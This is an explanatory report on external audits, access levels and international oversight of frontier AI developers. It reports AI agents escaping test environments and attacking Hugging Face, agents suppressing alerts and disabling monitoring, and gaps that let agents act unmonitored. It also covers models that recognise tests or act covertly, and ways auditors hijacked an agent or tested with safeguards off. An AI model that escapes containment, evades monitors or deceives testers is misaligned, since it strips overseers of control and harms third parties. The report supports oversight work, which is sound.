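# Whether AI developers and governments accept external audits and international oversight

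## Kinds of outside oversight and what accepting them means

Outside oversight of advanced AI means that people who do not answer to an AI developer, or to the government that hosts it, check what that developer or government is doing. The mildest form is a few weeks of invited testing before a product goes on sale, and the most demanding, which for AI remains a proposal, is inspection of data centres by an international body. Nearly all oversight depends on either a company deciding to let in an auditor or a state deciding to let in a foreign or international inspector.

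Those decisions became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that by early October both companies had promised to bring in outside experts, and their leaders had signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to external auditors.

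### What a developer is and what it holds

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of general benchmarks. It uses capability rather than spending or computing power because risk follows more directly from what a system can do. A company can therefore stop being a frontier developer if its models don't improve as others advance. A firm that builds on someone else's model counts as a developer only if it trains that model further and makes it significantly more capable.

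A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Much of the argument about oversight is about how much access outsiders should get to them. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input.

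Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Overseers are interested in it because chips sit in buildings and draw electricity, so an outsider may be able to count them. Model weights are harder to track because a copy fits on a few disks.

### Five kinds of checking

Proposals for oversight use overlapping terms, such as assessment, testing, assurance and monitoring. This section distinguishes five kinds of oversight, ordered from least to most burdensome for the party being overseen.

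An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run most evaluations themselves. The best-known outside testers are AI security institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the leading example. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute sees models before release under voluntary agreements with the major developers. So a developer like Google gives AISI early access to its model but can withdraw that access whenever it likes.

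The American counterpart is in the Commerce Department. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a Commerce unit with the same job, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is apparently the same body under a new name. In late September, President Trump had told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", although Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that his order gives the new term the same meaning. The Slovenian newspaper Delo, in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, puts CAISSI's yearly budget at $15 million and AISI's at almost $90 million, even though the developers are in the United States.

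Testing only the finished model misses many risks. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses only internally, long before release. Others depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

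An external audit is an independent party's check of a developer's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine model internals, training processes, compute allocation and governance records, and interview staff. They grade the confidence an audit can support on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. The closest current example began in November 2026 and is described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six Apollo staff are working inside OpenAI for four months as embedded evaluators, also called embedded assessors. They investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors during training, evaluation and internal use. I would hesitate to call this a full audit because there is no agreed standard. Krywko reported in *Can independent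 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field has not settled what a rigorous audit involves.

An audit exposes much more of a company than an evaluation does, because outsiders see how the company works as well as what it makes. But the company can still limit what they see through the contract. OpenAI, for example, chooses which employees Apollo's team may speak to, and it can withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

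A host cannot refuse an inspection, because inspectors belong to a body with authority under a law or treaty to demand records, entry or access. For example, under agreements with states, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear plants, count the material and put seals on it. Hosts often negotiate for managed access, which means rules that let inspectors answer a specific question while the host protects unrelated secrets.

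Supervision is an ongoing relationship in which a public authority sets duties, receives reports and can order changes, so the company gives up some control over its decisions as well as information. Delo reports that the Chinese government has sent officials from its internet regulator and its main planning commission into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on the release of the most advanced models. Such talks concern what the company may do next, which an auditor has no power to decide.

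Verification means checking that another party to an agreement is keeping it. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for confirming any specific claim, such as a figure for training compute. Verification is most demanding between states, because the inspector may be a rival. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Delo observes that neither government yet gets the information it would need from its own leading companies. Even if both did, Washington couldn't know whether Beijing had reported every serious incident unless somebody it trusted could look at Chinese records, and Beijing would have the same problem with American records.

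This ranking is rough because it combines two things that can vary independently, how much the outsider sees and whether the overseen party can refuse. Six invited researchers with good access may well learn more than an official with a warrant. Chinese authorities have wide powers over technology companies, but according to Delo, some agencies lack the technical capacity to judge an advanced model, and many of the experts who could do so work in private institutes with no right to demand access.

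### Three positions of a government

Governments are most often discussed as overseers of the companies in their countries. The American federal government does rather little of this oversight. Delo notes that no federal law or rule requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed such laws.

The same government is overseen when the question concerns its own AI systems or facilities on its territory. The Pentagon's AI office supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, and its head described the aim as "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. An audit of a private developer would not by itself open such programmes to outside scrutiny. Foreign oversight of them would need the state's consent, perhaps through a multilateral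 body, which several states set up and which draws its authority from their agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for something similar at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. He wanted a multilateral framework by the following year, backed by independent and credible oversight, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

Governments also control foreign overseers' access to their companies. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The National Law Review, in *AI Company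 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The summer's restrictions were temporary, but British testers continued to have trouble getting access to new models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, and ITPro, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, could not establish why. But AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. Later in September, the White House was reported to have asked both companies to keep new models from British testers pending an American review. By 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cited a Telegraph report that the White House had changed its mind. Narayan confirmed that AISI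 was testing again, and added that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Oversight by a foreign body therefore depends on more than a company's willingness. AISI's agreements were with the developers and did not bind the US government.

### Four steps of acceptance

"Accepting oversight" can describe anything from a friendly remark to a published report that forces a company to change its plans. It helps to ask how far the overseen party has gone:

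1. It endorses oversight, in a speech, an essay or a post.
2. It signs up, by putting its name to a contract, an accord or a treaty.
3. It grants access, so that outsiders actually see the models, records, people or buildings in question.
4. It lets the overseer publish the findings, and it allows those findings to change what happens next.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), welcomes company leaders' calls for embedded outside evaluators and links to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, among others. The hundred or so signatories then set out what they would need to see before they believed these endorsements, including evaluators with full editorial control and no payment that depends on the findings.

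OpenAI's case shows the gap between endorsing outside oversight and granting access. In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". When OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors in November, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but clearly falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair. OpenAI has reached the third step,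 but with narrower access than Altman described.

What evaluators may publish is also open to negotiation. Amodei proposed that evaluators inside Anthropic have the right to publish. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that she expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

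The steps apply separately to each kind of oversight. Companies have already acted on outside evaluations. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which AISI and CAISI found safety problems before a release and the developers fixed them. The same companies may have done no more than speak favourably about inspection. In *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier. A mention in a speech is at most the first step, and the organisers of the Barbados summit did not intend to negotiate formal rules there.

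A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, shows how a company can stop at the second step without breaking its word. In March its chief executive writes that AI companies need outside auditors. In May Larkfield signs a public commitment to annual external audits. The commitment names no auditor, sets no date for the first audit and leaves the scope to mutual agreement. When an audit organisation applies, Larkfield's lawyers ask for a narrower scope, its security team wants the auditors to use only company laptops, and the engineers whom the auditors most need to interview are busy with a large training run. The requests are not absurd, but a year later the two sides are still exchanging drafts, and Larkfield has missed no deadline because the commitment set none. If the auditors are foreign, Larkfield's government may forbid the visit even if the company agrees to it.

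## What an auditor needs to see

After a developer agrees to an audit, the two sides still have to settle what the auditors may examine. "Access to the model" could mean anything from an ordinary customer's login to working on site with a copy of the training code. The usual terms for these kinds of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper took black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing, with grey-box meaning a partial view of a model's internals. It added outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a company builds and uses a model, such as code, training data and internal test results.

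Until then, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading commercial models had mostly sent inputs and read outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that such testing cannot justify much confidence in a model. A tester can find failures by querying a model but cannot rule them out, because the possible inputs are practically endless. A tester who can also examine the model's internals has more ways to find failures and can sometimes gather evidence that a particular failure is absent. Casper and colleagues concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had and should get deeper access when a case demands more scrutiny.

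### Queries, with safeguards on and off

With black-box access, a tester can find out how a system responds to its users, for example whether it writes working exploit code on request. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for any informative audit, because the results show how the system would behave. An auditor who read only documents and code might be studying a different system from the one in use. Black-box access also exposes little, because the tester learns what an unreleased model can do, which a rival would like to know, but not how to build it.

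Testers often cannot tell why a model responded as it did. If it does not explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, it may lack the information, the developer may have trained it to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. Some testers can now read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which helps them distinguish a refusal from a lack of information.

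Developers can also give testers a model with some safeguards switched off. They may disable the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. Testers can then estimate what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, received the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the raw chain of thought. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes a joint exercise, made public in August 2025, in which the two competitors each relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the other could run its tests.

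Such tests measure underlying capability, but not how well the public product is protected, as OpenAI (2026) pointed out in August. An auditor who wants to assess both needs access to the unprotected model as well as the public product. Handing over the unprotected model is dangerous, however. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious evaluator could use it to carry out a cyberattack. Accidents may be the more ordinary worry. In the same August notice, OpenAI disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. It attributed this to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities.

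### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. Auditors use it to look for abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid almost all the safety measures in a language model. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune, or whose weights might leak, because an attacker could fine-tune them the same way.

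A positive result can be hard to interpret. With enough training examples, the auditors may have taught the model something it did not know before, and the retrained model isn't the one the public uses. Most of the secrets at risk concern safety. Anyone who obtains the auditors' training examples could use them to remove the model's safeguards.

Some testers also see log-probabilities, which measure how likely a model is to produce each possible next word or piece of a word. Testers can use them to estimate the rate of a rare behaviour without collecting thousands of answers. But an outsider can use the same numbers to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, which developers prefer to keep secret.

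White-box access lets auditors use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input or the model's internals would alter the output. Auditors can follow the gradients towards an input that makes the model fail, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. They can also alter the model's activations and observe how it behaves. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which methods of this kind uncovered dangerous capabilities that questioning the model had not revealed. These results support what Casper and colleagues had argued a year earlier.

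One example is an audit for sycophancy, in which the auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what each would like to hear. If she can only question the chatbot, her evidence that it doesn't is limited to conversations in which it didn't. With white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, she can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, although the classifier may just have been too weak. Tools for reading a model's internals were still imperfect in 2024, and researchers had thoroughly explained only how networks perform simple tasks. A model's internals also don't show why the company trained it as it did, or where it is running.

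Developers need to keep the model's weights secret. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors submit analyses to run on the developer's servers and receive only the results, which they call de facto white-box access. Someone still has to decide which results are safe to release. Releasing a small subset of the weights may be harmless, but certain combinations of weights and activations could let a skilled outsider reconstruct the rest. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company. For the most sensitive material, developers may eventually be able to use secure enclaves or cryptographic proofs.

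### Records and people

An auditor may have full access to a model and still know little about the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of information beyond public sources, from system prompts to board minutes. The main ones serve rather different purposes:

- Training data gives auditors an idea of what a model may have learned. Researchers who examined public datasets found child-abuse material that the people who compiled them had overlooked.
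- Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, can show when a behaviour first appeared. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, that it had given assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates.
- Logs record what a model did in real work, when nobody was testing it.
- Compute records, if they are complete, reveal training runs that the company has not mentioned.
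- Staff can describe how the company works in practice. In an NPR story that Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale says that employees help assessors find their blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing."
- Board papers show what the company's leaders knew and who took a decision.

According to Tom's Guide, METR's proposed method for investigating incidents combines transcripts, interviews and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the model's behaviour. Auditors would still need to test the model, because documents and interviews contain only what people wrote down or are willing to say.

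Knowing how a system fits together can also make ordinary testing more productive. In 2025 the American testing body CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, which helped its team understand the architecture. The team later found two security flaws that it at first thought were useless to attackers because of other defences. By combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, the testers took control in about half of their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They might have succeeded without early access, but they would have had to work out more for themselves.

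These records contain much of what a competitor would want to copy, including how a developer selects its data and designs its training. Security documents show attackers where the defences are. An auditor who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that developers already run this risk with their own staff, because they regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

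Deep access also produces more material than a small team can read. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they wrote that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Charnock and colleagues treat time as a separate part of an auditor's access, alongside the model and the information about it. With less than three weeks, they say, testers can usually run the tests they already have but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

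Researchers also define the levels of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside the box. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" unless a report lists what the testers could do.

Auditors' access has changed more slowly than the vocabulary for describing it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a company had trained a model. By October, METR was arguing that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements allow for access to source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation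 needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What outsiders can learn from published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer prevent most tests of that model. Anyone with suitable hardware, including a foreign government's testers, can run the model, fine-tune it, study its activations and publish the results without the developer's permission. If the weights were not public, foreign testers would need the developer's cooperation and perhaps that of the developer's government.

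Open models have also helped researchers test closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on an open model. Researchers then found that the same inputs worked on the closed models.

But published weights are only the finished product, so outsiders can't tell from them what data the company used or which warnings it ignored during training. They also can't see what other models the company runs internally, how it monitors them, or whether a thief could copy the ones it hasn't released. The company's hosted version of the same model may also behave differently, because it has its own filters, instructions and tools. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. Published weights make that mistake easy because outsiders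 can examine the open model so thoroughly.

Publishing a model is also a drastic way to permit testing, because anyone can download it, including people who want to misuse it. If a tester later finds a dangerous capability, the developer can't recall the copies.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Access determines what auditors could find out, but readers also need to know how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues intend their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

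| Level | Duration | What the auditors examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through an interface, including versions with filters off; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems, partly from the inside; samples of logs and training data; compute records; past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
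| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model from the inside; any process or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and visits at short notice | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They can notice dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would miss anything the company deliberately hid, and they can say very little about the company's other systems.

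AAL-2 auditors use the company's documents to decide where to look, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's internal tests, check whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

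Auditors start checking for deliberate deception at AAL-3. The audit covers everything the company does, and auditors follow major decisions as staff make them. They also use compute accounting, matching the company's chip use to declared purposes, so a large undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained chip use. Brundage and colleagues expect such an audit to uncover most concealment, but it depends on the auditors' monitoring tools working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone who thought the company would take any opportunity to cheat wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high.

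AAL-4 is for that sceptic. The idea comes partly from arms control, and the paper suggests that verifying safety cooperation between the United States and China might require it. Several independently selected teams would make unannounced inspections, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Even then, a completely new method of evasion might get past them.

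Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment begins soon, but they describe both dates as uncertain.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that spent a year exchanging drafts with its auditors, finally lets them examine one claim, that its monitoring would catch a model that worked against the company. The monitor is a second AI model that reads transcripts of what Larkfield's agents do and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

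The auditors have four weeks for an AAL-1 audit of Larkfield. They instruct the model to sabotage 50 coding tasks without being noticed, and the monitor flags 46 of the attempts. The result is useful, but it covers only the kinds of sabotage the auditors thought of. Larkfield has also signed a statement that the monitor covers every agent in the company, which the auditors have no way to check.

An AAL-2 team has five months and can see logs. It picks a sample of internal jobs and looks for the transcript of each. It finds that agents that engineers start from one old tool leave no transcript, so the monitor does not cover them. The auditors also check what staff did about a sample of alerts, and an engineer tells them that nobody reads the weekend's alerts until Monday. Larkfield's claim was false in two ways that the auditors could not have discovered by questioning the model. Larkfield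 fixes both problems, but there may be others in the teams the auditors did not sample.

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each sent a researcher to review OpenAI's internal monitoring. With access to code, documents and some technical staff, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The review was as short as an AAL-1 audit but had deeper access to internal code than AAL-1 requires, which suggests that a real engagement may not match a single level.

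At AAL-3, Larkfield's auditors can compare the compute records with the monitor's transcripts over several years. A job that used chips but left no transcript would stand out. They can also study the model's activations for signs of deception that don't appear in its written reasoning. A difficulty specific to this claim is that AAL-3 auditors assume their own monitoring works. If they rely on the same logs as Larkfield, a model that can alter those logs could mislead both.

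Tamper-evident logs at AAL-4 would remove much of that worry, and hardware checks and surprise visits could rule out hidden machines on which Larkfield runs the model unmonitored. The assurance levels grade how little the auditors have to trust the company, but Larkfield's claim that the monitor would catch such a model also depends on what the model might do. The claim is therefore partly a prediction, because the model might try something that neither the company nor the auditors have imagined.

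It may therefore be better to break such a claim into parts that auditors can check separately. Mowshowitz quotes four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo mainly needs access to the model to check the claim about tests, but it needs OpenAI's records to check the claims about training and internal use.

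### Models that recognise tests

Relying on a behavioural test means assuming that the model would act much the same way outside it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the specific settings tested. The problem is worse if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

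In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI then trained versions of two models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that better recognition of tests may have affected the results, which could account for some of the drop. The research also depended on being able to read and trust the models' written reasoning, which Casper and colleagues had warned is often not faithful to how a model reaches its answer.

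Deeper access helps somewhat. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full reports and transcripts of a developer's own tests could help outsiders tell whether a model behaves well generally or only when it recognises a test. Apollo had raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Logs of ordinary internal work may be even more informative, because that work looks less like a test. But the logs will contain few examples of misbehaviour if it is rare, and perhaps none that anyone notices if the model hides it well.

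If a developer trains a model on the auditors' questions, the model may do well on the test without being any safer elsewhere. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise that they won't train on evaluation data. They suggest that auditors put distinctive marker text in their tests and later check whether a model has learned it.

### Findings that expire

An audit describes a system at a particular time, and AI systems change quickly. A developer can alter a model's risks without changing its weights, by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Providers have also switched evaluators to a weaker or compressed version of a model, without notice, when demand was high. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

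In their review of monitoring at OpenAI, for example, METR and Redwood assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. They announced their findings on 22 October, so the public learned about the weaknesses of a system that had been changing for three months. Giving auditors more time can make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change so much during a 20-day pre-release evaluation that the company releases a substantially different version from the one evaluated.

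Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company about as often as that part changes. Auditors would review slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and would return after a major training run, a release or an incident. Automated tools would monitor the deployed model for changes in behavior. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covers, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if the company changed them significantly.

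It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system are significant enough to require another audit. Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters, but AI auditors have not agreed on how much more capable a model must become, or how far a filter must loosen, to justify a new review.

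## Why developers resist audits

The leading developers have signed a White House accord that commits them to external audits, so it is hard for them to oppose audits in principle. Their reasons for resisting become clear when they negotiate what auditors may see, take away and publish. Several of these reasons are good, but most are better arguments for restricting auditors than for excluding them.

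### Trade secrets

Reuters reported in October 2026 that AI companies fear evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. An auditor could remember much of a developer's know-how, such as which mixture of training data worked or which promising idea failed, and the company would struggle to prove that the auditor had passed it on. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that auditors who work with several companies can spread good safety practices among them, but a developer may reasonably ask how those auditors will keep its other information confidential.

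Supporters of audits usually reply that companies already open sensitive records to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues list financial auditors, potential acquirers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who are hackers hired to find security holes. Penetration testers are probably the closest comparison, because they learn how an attacker could break in. Financial auditors are a weaker comparison, since a company's accounts reveal little about how to build its product.

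When METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. Those rules can't stop anyone from remembering an idea, but they make it hard to leave with files. Some of the protection also limited what the public could learn. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions.

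### Theft of the weights

Stolen weights are a separate worry, because a thief can use them without understanding how the company made the model. The more likely danger is that someone steals them from the auditor. A small nonprofit can't defend its computers against a foreign intelligence service as well as a large company can, so giving it a copy of the weights would make them easier to steal.

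Auditors seldom need a copy of the model because they can work on the developer's machines, as Casper and colleagues proposed. An attacker could still hijack an auditor's account, but developers already face that risk with their own researchers' accounts.

A developer weighing the security risk of an auditor's extra login should also consider the security holes that the auditor helps it find and close. During the summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents obtained secret keys and credentials that exposed some internal data to the public internet, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR and Redwood then found a possible way for the company's Codex coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

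### Delay

Reuters reports that AI companies and the Trump administration have promoted outside evaluation as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. Their support may not extend to audits that delay a launch. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, releases a model every three months. If it has to wait the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations, and can't do its own testing during that time, it loses nearly a third of each cycle.

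Auditors can do much of their work without delaying a release. They can examine security, governance and monitoring throughout the year, and they can start testing on early checkpoints of a model. Only tests of the final version have to wait until it is ready. But auditors who are never allowed to delay a release can do little about a bad one. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' own safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Outside auditors hired by the same company might feel the same pressure.

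Skipping an audit can also delay a developer's work. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California says that on 25 September 2026 the company announced a pause in training its most capable models and that it ended the pause on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

### Findings as evidence in court

An audit report is a dated, written record of a company's weaknesses. If the company later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can use the report to argue that it knew about them. In a computer security case in 2020, an American federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report that the security firm Mandiant had written on its data breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on interviews with people who deal with breaches,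 found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing down their recommendations. AI developers' lawyers may well give the same advice about audits.

California's suit against OpenAI is an example of this exposure. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders that would change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants.

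OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would come to $400,000, roughly the price of the lightest kind of audit. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which would make the total far larger. Court orders could also restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which might matter more than the money. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

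California's suit against OpenAI uses outside findings but doesn't appear to be based mainly on them. The introduction to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that "OpenAI and third parties" have identified attacks similar to the one on Hugging Face, but it doesn't name an outside evaluator. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the suit covers incidents that outside researchers found and others that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. Headwaters Wire, an AI-assisted news service, reports that the state counts about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board and about 700 in the Hugging Face attack. METR published both figures in August, but OpenAI released its own report alongside METR's, so the state may have taken them from either.

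The most damaging figure came from OpenAI, which, Xinhua reports, acknowledged 80 or more loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The higher figure also exceeds the number outside researchers had discovered. It is the company's own count of cases and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta also cited what OpenAI had published about itself. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), this included its disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI would probably still have faced most of this case if it had turned away every outside evaluator.

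The state alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards, and a critical audit report in the company's files would make that easier to prove. But the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, so OpenAI could not defend itself against this complaint by saying it hadn't looked. Much of the case concerns a gap between what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards and what it did. Auditors check for that kind of gap, and an earlier audit might have led OpenAI to fix its monitoring or promise less.

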